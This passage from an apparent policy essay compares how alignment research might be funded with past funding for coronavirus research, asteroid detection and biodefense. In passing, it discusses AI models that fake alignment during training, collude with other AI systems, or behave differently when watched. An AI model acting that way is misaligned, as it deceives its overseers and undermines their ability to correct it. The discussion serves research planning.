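AI companies make a similar choice with computing power. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one leading company that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. In the model, a regulator can change these shares to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get and no advance arrives more than 12 months late.

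The model covers the 18 months between an AI system that can automate programming and one that outperforms the best human experts. Each month spent at a dangerous level of capability adds risk, as does each step to a higher level. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example by studying systems already in use, and the rest has diminishing returns to computing power. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

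With the starting shares, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes that figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent.

The regulator can get computing power for extra safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive but does not delay any advance. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each advance but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. Overall, a unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces cumulative risk 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

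But slower progress also delays the day when the company finishes its capability research and can use those chips for other things. If the chips can serve customers at once, the delay matters a lot, and the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers' share. If they can't, the delay matters much less, and some of the computing power should come from capability research as well. In the baseline case, the answer changes when customers would get 63.5 percent of computing power after the research ends.

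The answer also depends on how the company divides its computing power at the start. Capability research is the better place to take computing power from when it uses more than 64 percent of the total. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes computing for free users, so the research share could be below 64 percent. The computing power should also come from capability research if the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30 percent of their services, because each further cut hurts them more. This is the same reasoning as in the three-line example, with services and risk in place of DALYs.

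Timing matters as well. The table begins with the starting shares, which do not reduce service to customers. The other three rules also keep capability research at 50 percent, and each reduces that service by the same total amount.

| Safety share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

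Early spending does more because knowledge gained at the start protects against nearly all of the risk still to come. Customers also lose less service, because the company then has fewer chips and weaker models, so each percentage point of computing power provides less.

The fall from 75 to 51 percent is the result of one scenario, not a forecast. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. If it starts at 75 percent but a 12-month pause would cut it only to 50, the best result is 58 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI passes the best human experts. In a version where the danger continues, the risk stays above 99 percent with a constant 14.5 percent safety share.

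Gan uses minimax regret to choose shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The calculation compares thousands of constant divisions under 13 sets of assumptions. For each set, it finds how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under each division than under the best one, and it picks the division whose largest excess is smallest. If freed chips can serve customers, that division gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, no other division tested does better. In the other three, its excess is at most 5.9 percentage points.

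That is weaker evidence than it seems that a regulator can act without knowing how productive safety research is, because most of the decision is already made once customers' losses are limited. The regulator only has to decide how to use a fixed sacrifice. A public funder has to decide how large the sacrifice should be, which depends on how productive the research is. Regret also looks small when every option is bad. With safety research a quarter as effective, the chosen division lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

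### Approaches that fail for different reasons

A funder also has to divide the money within alignment research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains why spreading it across methods can help. If ten safety methods each fail 10 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case in 10 billion. But if they always fail in the same cases, using all ten is no safer than using one.

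The more reliable method can be the worse investment if it tends to fail in the same cases as an existing one. Suppose the existing method fails 10 percent of the time. A second method that also fails 10 percent of the time, but fails in 80 percent of the cases where the first does, leaves an 8 percent chance that both fail. A second method that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3 percent chance.

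Dung and Mai test seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims during training. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Training on feedback from another AI system and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one are vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between AI systems. Companies can adopt all three methods cheaply, but combining them would add little protection.

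Two other methods complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, which doesn't require people to be able to judge the model's answers. If the two methods are compatible, together they cover every condition except the one in which a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

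These are judgments from theory, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the table, but both would probably produce less capable or more expensive systems. Dung and Mai expect companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to develop them. That is a good reason to include them in a public portfolio, although they will reduce the risk only if someone uses the resulting systems in place of more capable ones.

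Funding many academic subjects, as the Alignment Project does, doesn't guarantee this kind of spread. An economist's project and a mathematician's could both rely on people being able to check an AI system's answers, and both would fail once the answers became too hard to check.

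## What pandemic research received before 2020

Funders can check these methods against coronaviruses, but not yet against an AI catastrophe. By the end of 2019, dangerous coronaviruses had killed fewer than 2,000 people, and a small group of virologists had been warning for years that another could cause a pandemic. Funders had to decide how much to spend in response to that warning before COVID-19 proved it right.

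### Money that followed outbreaks

Until 2002 virologists knew coronaviruses mainly as a cause of colds in people and of serious disease in pigs and cats. Then SARS emerged in China. By July 1, 2003, the World Health Organization had counted 8,447 cases and 811 deaths, according to The Scientist's *Bright Outlook for SARS Research Funding*. NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, raised its SARS funding that year from at most $5 million to $51 million, according to Quartz. The number of NIH grants for coronavirus research rose from 28 in 2002 to 103 in 2008 and then fell steeply, as Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020) reports. MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that emerged in 2012, brought a short recovery.

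*The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* (Head, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers infectious disease grants from 987 public and philanthropic funders between 2000 and 2017. Coronaviruses received about $492 million, or 0.5 percent of the total, and NIH provided $381 million of that. Nearly half of the coronavirus money came in 2004, just after SARS ($149.5 million), and 2015, after MERS ($87.7 million). Funding averaged about $16 million a year in the other 16 years.

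Funding for other viruses followed the same pattern. Funders awarded 68 percent of their Ebola grant money in the four years from the 2014 epidemic, and 96 percent of their Zika grant money in 2016 and 2017.

*Blind Spot*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives a higher figure of nearly $700 million for NIH's coronavirus research between SARS and early 2020. It covers a slightly different period, and analysts disagree about which projects to count. The two totals imply that NIH spent an average of $21 million to $41 million a year.

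Researchers left the field when funding fell. Brenda Hogue of Arizona State University stopped work on a SARS vaccine when funding dropped in 2008. "They rush in and they rush out," Susan Weiss, a virologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark. Larger teams fared better. Ralph Baric and Mark Denison kept their grants and later showed that remdesivir, a drug first developed for hepatitis C, could work against coronaviruses.

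However, the number of papers on coronaviruses doubled between 2008 and 2018, according to *One-year in*, a study of COVID-19 publications. Biology papers as a whole grew about as fast. Some of the coronavirus papers concerned a disease of pigs, and papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. Still, coronavirus research made up roughly the same share of biology as before, despite two outbreaks of deadly new viruses.

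Anyone comparing NIH's spending with disease burden would have had trouble seeing the funding for pandemic research. NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)*, published on February 24, 2020, lists spending on 292 areas, with separate lines for West Nile virus and valley fever but none for coronaviruses.

### Proposals that reviewers turned down

Maria Elena Bottazzi's team at Baylor College of Medicine asked the US government in 2016 to fund a single vaccine against many coronaviruses. Bottazzi, a virologist, recalls officials telling her there was no interest, according to The New York Times (2021). Her team also lost its funding for a SARS vaccine that had worked in mice and that manufacturers could have made at scale. The researchers stored it in a freezer and turned to other work.

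A year later, three leading vaccine researchers, including Andrew Ward and Jason McLellan, sent NIAID a similar proposal. *The Dream Vaccine* (Cohen, 2021) reports that reviewers called the plan "outstanding" but gave it a low priority score, which ended its chance of funding. They wrote that "the significance for developing a pan-coronavirus vaccine may not be high".

The vaccine's importance depended almost entirely on the chance of another serious coronavirus outbreak. The reviewers seem to have relied on a low estimate of that chance, but peer reviewers don't have to state how likely a hazard is, so nobody could challenge the estimate.

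Journalists reported these two cases only after COVID-19 had emerged, so the cases are weak evidence of how often reviewers make this mistake. NIH was rejecting about four in five applications at the time. Some of those must have concerned hazards that have still not occurred, and such rejections go unreported.

### What the methods would have given in 2019

SARS and MERS killed nobody in the United States. The recorded American burden of coronaviruses in 2019 was zero, excluding those that cause colds, which burden tables don't list separately. Coronavirus research would therefore get nothing under either funding rule.

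Counting deaths abroad helps only a little:

1. SARS killed about 800 people and MERS roughly 850 by the end of 2019, or about 97 a year over 17 years.
2. At 42 years of life per death, the figure from the pandemic simulations, that is about 4,000 DALYs a year. This is generous, since many MERS patients were elderly.
3. At NIH's average of $313 per DALY, coronaviruses would get about $1.3 million a year. The elasticity rule, starting from the middle of the fitted line, gives about $14 million.

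Measured by research money per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), coronaviruses were overfunded. Head and colleagues divide each infection's total research money from 2000 to 2017 by its DALYs in 2017, which gives $772 for HIV/AIDS, $33 for pneumonia and $9,740 for African sleeping sickness, the highest in their ranking. The same calculation for coronaviruses, with 4,000 DALYs, gives about $123,000. Head and colleagues warn that DALYs are not a fair measure for viruses like Ebola, which cause few cases in most years but can spread quickly.

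Using expected burden would have worked better, though perhaps not in 2019. The best published estimate at the time, by Fan and colleagues in 2018, was 720,000 deaths a year from influenza alone. If Americans suffer 2.8 percent of those deaths, as in the later simulations, the US burden is about 860,000 DALYs a year, and both rules would allocate about $270 million to it. NIH already spent $384 million on influenza in 2019, including seasonal influenza. A funder following the estimate would therefore have changed influenza funding little and given nothing to coronaviruses, which the estimate didn't include.

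To include coronaviruses, the funder would have had to guess how many deaths they would cause. SARS and MERS had both infected people on several continents without becoming pandemics, so a cautious analyst might have put expected deaths from coronaviruses at a tenth of those from influenza. Madhav and colleagues later used simulations to estimate that coronaviruses would cause 890,000 deaths a year, more than half as many as influenza, but they had already seen COVID-19.

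| Basis for the burden | DALYs a year | Average rule | Elasticity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, United States | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recorded, worldwide | 4,000 | $1.3 million | $14 million |
| Expected in the US, a tenth of influenza's | 86,000 | $27 million | $76 million |
| Expected in the US, simulations of 2023 | 1.1 million | $330 million | $300 million |

NIH spent $21 million to $41 million a year on coronaviruses, close to what the average rule gives with the cautious guess. With the 2023 estimate, coronaviruses would have received roughly 7 to 16 times as much. Expected burden can lead a funder to take a hazard seriously before it causes harm, but only if someone has already judged it to be serious.

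A break-even calculation is less sensitive to that judgement. At $10 million per death prevented, spending $76 million a year breaks even if it prevents about eight American deaths a year. On the cautious guess, coronaviruses would kill about 2,000 Americans in an average year, so the research would have to reduce the risk by only 0.4 percent. But Ebola, Nipah and several other viruses would have passed the same test.

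### The 2016 commission

In January 2016, an international commission chaired by Peter Sands, a former chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, proposed spending $4.5 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, or 65 cents for each person in the world. According to Medical Xpress' *Future pandemics pose massive risks to human lives, global economic security* (2016), up to $3.4 billion would strengthen health systems in poorer countries, and $1 billion would pay for research on vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment. The rest would go to WHO and to emergency funds.

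The commission justified the sum by the expected loss from pandemics, which it estimated could average more than $60 billion a year for the world economy. The whole plan would pay for itself by preventing 7.5 percent of that loss, even without counting lives saved. The commission expected at least one pandemic in the next 100 years and put the chance of four or more at 20 percent. If pandemics arrive at random at a steady rate, the 20 percent estimate implies about 2.3 per century. At that rate, the chance of at least one within four years is 9 percent, and COVID-19 emerged a little under four years after the report.

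Governments adopted parts of the plan. CEPI, the vaccine funder behind the 2018 portfolio analysis, began work in 2017 and included MERS among its first targets. WHO put SARS and MERS on its list of priority diseases in 2017 and 2018, but the listing came with no budget. Research on the two diseases did not grow relative to research on other diseases, according to *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*.

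Pandemic research mostly didn't receive the money. Head and colleagues' totals for all infectious disease research fell from $5.6 billion in 2016 to $4.2 billion in 2017, although the yearly figures vary a lot. For fiscal year 2020, Congress gave $100 million to pandemic preparedness in its global health budget, according to *President Trump's Dangerous Pattern of Slashing Global Health Programs*, a page from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Democratic minority. The president had asked for $90 million. In September 2019 the government also ended funding for Predict, which searched for dangerous viruses in wildlife in 31 countries.

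Funding was much easier to find once the pandemic had begun. NIH alone made 2,401 grants for COVID-19 research in 2020 and 2021, worth $4.2 billion, according to *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic*. That is about four times the annual research budget the commission had requested for the whole world. In 2021, the G20 panel asked for an average of $34 billion a year, more than seven times the commission's total request.

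### Specific viruses and general tools

Companies had effective vaccines within a year after scientists identified the COVID-19 virus, and most of the research behind those vaccines was not about coronaviruses. The pandemic is therefore not clear evidence that NIH should have spent much more on coronaviruses.

*NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues, 2021) adds up the cost of the NIH grants that supported published papers on ten technologies COVID-19 vaccine developers were using. The total for 2000 to 2019 was $17.2 billion. Vaccines made from laboratory-grown proteins accounted for $9.65 billion and DNA vaccines for $4.6 billion, with some grants counting toward more than one technology. Funding for vaccines against particular threats, including coronaviruses, Ebola and Zika, rose with each outbreak and fell afterwards.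 Coronavirus vaccine funding peaked in 2005, declined until 2013, and peaked again in 2015.

The $17.2 billion probably overstates what NIH spent on the technologies, because the method counts a project's whole cost for the year even if the relevant paper was a small part of its work. The overstatement matters less for the comparison with coronaviruses, since the researchers used the same method for both.

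None of the three funding methods explains why NIH paid for this work. Researchers developed the technologies for use in gene therapy, molecular biology and drug delivery, so the burden of any one disease could have justified only part of the work. Only 9 percent of the money funded independent scientists' own proposals. Much more went to large centers, NIH's own laboratories and cooperative agreements, in which NIH helps direct the research.

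It would also have been hard to predict which vaccine technology would succeed. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a viral protein, and two other young technologies together received a little over $500 million of the $17.2 billion. In 2020, before results from the large trials were available, Kiszewski and colleagues worried that mRNA was over-represented among the leading candidates, because immature technologies usually fail more often. The first two COVID-19 vaccines authorized in the United States both used mRNA.

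Earlier research on coronaviruses still contributed to the response to COVID-19. In 2017 Ward, McLellan, Barney Graham of NIAID and others published a way to hold the MERS virus's spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognize. Moderna and Pfizer used the same method in their COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers at Oxford had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the carrier virus that they then adapted for COVID-19. NIH said in January 2020 that its work on the new virus built on earlier research on SARS and MERS.

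So most of the useful knowledge came from general research, but applying it quickly required a small amount of specific knowledge. A modest, steady budget for coronaviruses might have been more useful than the two bursts of funding. It is less clear that a very large budget would have produced a vaccine against all coronaviruses. Funders have put about $470 million into such vaccines since 2020, and regulators have not yet approved one. Kiszewski and colleagues note that billions of dollars have not produced a vaccine for HIV, while Ebola and dengue both have approved vaccines despite receiving little NIH vaccine money.

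### After the emergency

Funders soon took up the rejected idea. In November 2020 NIAID invited applications for research on broad coronavirus vaccines, and in March 2021 CEPI announced a program of up to $200 million. NIAID also awarded about $577 million in May 2022 to nine centers developing antiviral drugs against viruses that could cause pandemics, according to *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*.

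Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, tracked public and philanthropic grants for coronavirus vaccines worldwide from 2020 to 2025. The grants totaled more than $6.7 billion, about half of it in grants that began in 2020. Nearly all of the 2020 grants were for vaccines against SARS-CoV-2. The table shows the value of new grants by starting year.

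| Year | All coronavirus vaccine grants | Broadly protective vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $500 million | $199 million |
| 2023 | About $500 million | $99 million |
| 2024 | About $110 million | $35 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $26 million |

The United States provided nearly $2.5 billion from 2020 to 2023, but only about $6 million in 2025, none of it for broadly protective vaccines. Fleming and colleagues describe this as a return to near pre-pandemic levels. CEPI, which pays for such vaccines, funded their study.

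Some of the decline in American funding for new coronavirus vaccines makes sense. Existing vaccines still protect well against severe disease, and manufacturers can now redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly, which makes a stockpile of broad vaccines less attractive. But burden alignment doesn't explain why the funding nearly disappeared, because coronaviruses now had a large recorded burden, and COVID-19 was still killing tens of thousands of Americans a year in 2024.

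The 2025 figures don't include cancellations of earlier grants. That year the US health department ended dozens of pandemic preparedness projects, including centers working on antiviral drugs and on vaccines against several coronaviruses, according to Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid*. The department gave the end of the COVID-19 emergency as its reason, although much of the work concerned other viruses, such as Ebola and Nipah. In August 2025 it also cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

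Funding for general research has also been vulnerable. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) reviewed NIH's active grants for RNA vaccines and warned that growing scrutiny of this funding could threaten decades of progress.

The administration asked Congress to cut NIAID's budget by 36.4 percent for fiscal year 2026, to $4,175 million, but Congress provided about $6,546 million, almost the same as the year before. For 2027 the administration has requested $4,751 million, a cut of 27.4 percent. Congress has therefore kept most of the funding for infectious disease research so far, although the part for coronavirus vaccines has shrunk.

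### How far the comparison with AI goes

Alignment research could easily go through the same cycle. Britain promised more money for AI risks in October 2026, after a series of security incidents, but ministers might spend it elsewhere after a few quiet years. The Alignment Project's researchers would then face the choice that Hogue faced in 2008. Steady minimum funding would protect a small field better than a large sum after each incident. The reviewers of the 2017 proposal also resembled a computer science panel that admires an alignment project's methods but doubts the danger is real.

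The main difference is that pandemics had a historical record. Influenza had caused several in the previous century, so the commission could estimate how often pandemics occur and use their past costs to estimate the cost of the next one. But the record misled funders about coronaviruses, because all of that century's respiratory pandemics were influenza. There have been no AI catastrophes of any type, so an analyst can't estimate a rate even for a related hazard.

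Vaccine researchers also knew what a solution would look like. Doctors had used vaccines for two centuries, and an mRNA vaccine works in much the same way whichever viral protein it encodes, so general research transferred well to a new virus. Some alignment research also aims at general tools, such as methods for detecting deception in any model, but nobody knows whether tools that work on today's systems will work on much more capable ones.

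People could respond to COVID-19 after it had started. The virus killed millions, but most people survived, and scientists finished the work specific to the virus in under a year. For a hazard like that, a funder could reasonably rely on general research and a fast response. That plan would be poor for a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, because the alignment research would have to be finished beforehand.

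## How research on asteroid impacts came to be funded

Planetary defense means finding asteroids that could hit the Earth and deflecting them, and it too has to be ready before the disaster. Impacts have caused no significant loss of life in historical times, according to the US National Research Council's report *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), so burden alignment would give the field no funding. Yet NASA asked Congress for about $250 million for planetary defense in fiscal year 2024.

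### From impact rates to expected deaths

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth without waiting for an impact. They count the asteroids that come near the Earth and estimate how many they have missed from how often their telescopes pick up ones already catalogued. If nearly every sighting is a repeat, few remain to be found. Fireballs in the atmosphere and young craters on the Moon provide a rough check.

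In 2010 the committee put the number of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometer at about 940. On average, each has a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 in a million, or one impact every 665,000 years, close to the 700,000 in the committee's table:

| Diameter | Scale of damage | Average gap between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 meters | Local | 2,000 years |
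| 140 meters | Regional | 30,000 years |
| 300 meters | Continental | 100,000 years |
| 1 kilometer | Possibly global | 700,000 years |
| 10 kilometers | Mass extinction | 100 million years |

Estimating the deaths is much harder. The expert panel behind NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 kilometers wide would kill 10 percent of humanity, mainly through its effect on the climate, and that each larger size class would kill another 10 percent. The calculation for the smallest of these classes is:

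1. Asteroids in this class hit the Earth 0.306 times per million years.
2. Each impact kills 10 percent of about 6 billion people, or 600 million.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 184 deaths a year.

Adding the larger classes brings the total to 1,011 deaths a year. The panel got 322 when it assumed that asteroids start to cause global damage at about 2.5 kilometers, and 3,065 when it assumed about 1 kilometer. GiveWell (2013) calls asteroid risk "extremely quantifiable", which is more accurate for the rate of impacts than for the deaths.

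The estimated number of deaths falls as astronomers find asteroids, because they can calculate an asteroid's path for the next century and remove it from the estimate if it will miss the Earth. By 2010 they had found nearly 85 percent of those wider than a kilometer, and none had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within the century. The National Research Council estimated the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year, compared with 3 to 7 from sharks and 36,000 from earthquakes.

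Some of the fall came from new assumptions about tsunamis and the number of mid-sized asteroids, which the committee warned might not be justified. The estimate has since risen. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, the successor to the 2003 study, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) expected about 180 casualties a year from the asteroids that would still be undiscovered in 2023. Astronomers had found many more asteroids by then, but the researchers had rebuilt their damage model, and 95 percent of the risk in the new model came from the global effects of large impacts.

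### The value of finding nothing

The survey mainly produced information. Nearly all the asteroids that astronomers found were going to miss the Earth anyway, and the National Research Council notes that with a survey "one just learns more about that risk". A survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that will hit and someone then deflects it or evacuates the area.

Suppose an undiscovered asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the Earth this century and would kill 100 million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If astronomers find it, they will almost certainly learn that it will miss, and the discovery will have saved nobody. If it is on course to hit, the discovery could save 100 million people. If deflection always works, finding the asteroid saves 1,000 lives on average, so a funder can credit the survey with the whole fall in estimated risk, as in any value-of-information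 calculation. If deflection works half the time, the funder can credit the survey with only half of it.

The NASA panel estimated that asteroid impacts would still pose a risk averaging about 300 casualties a year in 2008, when the existing survey of large asteroids was due to end. It recommended a new survey to cut that to under 30. The panel valued each life at $1.6 million, scaling down an American figure of $6.96 million to match average world income, and added $98,000 per casualty for damaged infrastructure. Preventing 270 casualties a year would be worth about $458 million a year, while the whole survey would cost between $236 million and $397 million. In nearly all of the panel's scenarios, the benefits exceeded the cost within the first year of operation.

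The figure of 300 casualties a year overstates the deaths, because more than half of them were people whose homes a tsunami would flood, and the panel expected about 90 percent of those people to escape. Counting only likely deaths leaves about 154 a year. Removing 90 percent of those would be worth about $235 million a year, so a completed survey would still repay its cost within two years.

The panel's figures also show why a funder shouldn't simply rank projects by return per dollar. Running the main existing search program for another ten years would cost $12.5 million and return 181 times its cost. A one-meter space telescope in an orbit like that of Venus would cost $328 million and return 13 times its cost over the same period. But the existing program was too weak to meet the panel's goal, and choosing the space telescope instead would add about $2.1 billion in benefits for an extra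 $315 million.

### How the money came

In 1992 a NASA workshop proposed a network of search telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. Nobody built it as planned, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, an official history. Two years later fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, leaving scars that astronomers could see from Earth for months. The impacts gave the search new momentum.

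Until the late 1990s, asteroid searches competed with other planetary science for money, mainly on scientific merit. Carl Pilcher, a NASA science director, told Congress in May 1998 that the searches had received $1 million to $1.5 million a year under this system, which was "not sufficient". Astronomers were finding large asteroids at barely a tenth of the necessary rate. In the same testimony, which NASA reprinted in its 2003 study, Pilcher committed the agency to finding 90 percent of objects wider than a kilometer within ten years. NASA spent more than $3 million on the searches in 1998.

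Peer reviewers had judged the asteroid searches as astronomy, and the searches were probably no better by that standard than the proposals that beat them. Their value for safety counted only after NASA adopted a goal outside the competition. AISI's set-aside makes safety count for alignment research in much the same way.

Astronomers met the first goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder one in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. The 140-meter cutoff came from the 2003 panel, which had calculated that such a survey would remove 90 percent of the remaining risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometer.

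Congress set the target without providing the money to meet it. In 2010 the United States was spending about $4 million a year on the search for asteroids and well under $1 million on studying how to protect against them, according to the National Academies report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Three things to know about asteroids, certain death from the sky (eventually)* (2016). *Defending Planet Earth from Asteroid and Comet Strikes* (2010) reported that NASA could not meet the target unless Congress appropriated money for it. A task force chaired by two former astronauts estimated that a full program, including deflection tests, would cost $250 million to $300 million a year for a decade, according to *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Proposed to Fight Asteroids*.

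According to GiveWell, spending had reached about $20 million a year by 2013, but meeting the target even ten years late would have taken $50 million a year. That February a meteor exploded over Russia, injuring many people but killing no one, and the chairman of the House science committee announced a hearing. But at the start of 2019, according to Via Satellite's *NASA Eager for Near-Earth Object Detection Satellite* (2019), NASA was still "far behind schedule" and seeking support for an infrared space telescope. A later expert report, covered by SpaceNews, endorsed the telescope and blamed Congress, which it said had "failed to provide specific funding". When the deadline passed in 2020, astronomers had found about 40 percent of the asteroids.

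The large sums came only with space missions. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 meters wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about half an hour. The mission cost about $325 million. Given years or decades of warning, a similar mission could plausibly divert an asteroid of about that size away from the Earth, according to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025).

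NASA approved the infrared telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, later in 2022. Its budget is about $1.2 billion, and NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028. The telescope accounted for most of the $250 million request for 2024.

### Spending per expected death

NIH spends an average of $313 per DALY, or about $12,500 per death at the 40 DALYs per death used for an AI catastrophe. The table compares this with asteroid spending per death, which is each year's budget divided by the expected yearly deaths worldwide.

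| Year | Spending | Expected deaths a year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 1998 | $1–1.5 million | About 1,000 | $1,000–1,500 |
| 2010 | $4 million | 91 | $44,000 |
| 2013 | $20 million | 64–91 | $220,000–310,000 |
| 2024, requested | $250 million | 180 | $1.4 million |

The lower figure for 2013 comes from a conference presentation that GiveWell cites. The figure for 2024 is the 2017 study's count of casualties.

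Before 1998, asteroid searches received about a tenth of the NIH's average funding per DALY, and by 2024 the request for planetary defense was more than a hundred times that average. Most of the spending therefore came after astronomers had removed most of the risk, whereas a funder ranking by expected burden would have spent most of the money before then. At the NIH average, the search would have received about $13 million a year in the 1990s, based on 40,000 expected DALYs a year.

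That comparison counts deaths worldwide, but NIH's average covers only the American burden. If only American deaths were counted, about 4 percent of the total, the average rule would have given about $500,000 a year, and even the early searches would have looked overfunded.

Dividing one year's budget by one year's deaths also makes the recent spending look worse than it is, because a telescope is a one-time cost and its catalogue stays useful for about a century. Stokes and colleagues estimated that a survey costing between $750 million and $2 billion would cut expected casualties from 180 a year to fewer than 80. If NEO Surveyor did this for $1.2 billion, it would prevent 10,000 casualties over 100 years, at $120,000 each. Counting only Americans, the cost would be $3 million each, below the official value of a life. Discounting future benefits at 3 percent a year raises that cost to about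 $9.5 million, close to the official value, and allowing for the years the survey would take would raise it further.

### What made the case, and what alignment research has

For planetary defense, astronomers could measure how often asteroids hit Earth. Asteroids of all sizes move in predictable orbits, so frequent small impacts help calibrate estimates of how often large ones occur. Alignment researchers can count incidents in which AI systems break rules, but no comparable theory connects the number of small incidents to the chance of a catastrophe.

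The target was also easy to check. Astronomers estimate that there are about 25,000 near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide, and anyone can compare the catalogue with that number. Alignment research has measurable results too, such as the large fall in covert actions by OpenAI's o3. A funder could set a target of that kind, but nobody can say how much meeting it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The result would also go out of date sooner, because a safety test on one AI model reveals little about a more capable successor, whereas finding another asteroid doesn't change the risk from those already catalogued. Unlike asteroids, AI models can also behave differently when they are being watched.

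Deflecting an asteroid relies on ordinary physics, and DART has demonstrated part of the method. Alignment researchers have no proven way to control systems more capable than people. Deflecting an asteroid would not hurt any company's business, but a developer that withheld a system because tests showed it was dangerous would lose money and might leave the market to a competitor.

The comparison is less discouraging for research that measures the danger. NASA committed to a survey 24 years before DART, when nobody had tried to move an asteroid. It could justify the search because early warning would give engineers time to develop a remedy. Research on detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems has a similar justification, if the warning comes early enough for someone to act on it.

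## Research on biological attack and on climate change before the harm

Congress took decades to pay for a proper asteroid survey, but it has moved faster on other hazards. Federal spending on civilian biodefense (protecting the public from biological attack) rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Spending on climate research passed $1 billion a year in 1991, when most of the expected damage was still decades away. Neither budget was based on a comparison with disease burden. Critics of both programs have mostly objected to what the money was spent on.

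### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators, killing five people. At 40 DALYs per death, the letters caused about 200 DALYs. NIH's average of $313 per DALY would provide about $63,000 for that burden.

NIAID's biodefense budget instead grew 38-fold in three years. The yearly figures come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

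| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense | Other NIAID research |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million |
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million |
| 2005 | $1,658 million | $2,646 million |
| 2006 (estimate) | $1,664 million | $2,695 million |

A break-even calculation could have supported a sum this large. At $10 million per death prevented, spending $1.6 billion a year breaks even if it prevents an average of 160 American deaths a year. If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the research would have to reduce expected deaths by 16 percent. But by NIAID's account, the administration had already decided, without waiting for such a calculation and with support from both parties, to increase biodefense research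 dramatically. It had only to choose whether NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would get the money.

Starting in February 2002, NIAID asked panels of experts what to study, and it grouped microbes by how dangerous they would be as weapons. Category A contained the most serious threats, including the microbes that cause smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. Categories B and C contained microbes that would be harder to use or less likely to cause widespread harm.

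### Vaccines with one customer

Drug companies have little reason to develop a smallpox treatment, because nobody has smallpox and governments are almost the only customers. Congress therefore created Project BioShield, a ten-year reserve of $5.6 billion for buying medical products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, report that the money came in three payments: $885 million in 2004, $2.5 billion in 2005 and $2.2 billion in 2009.

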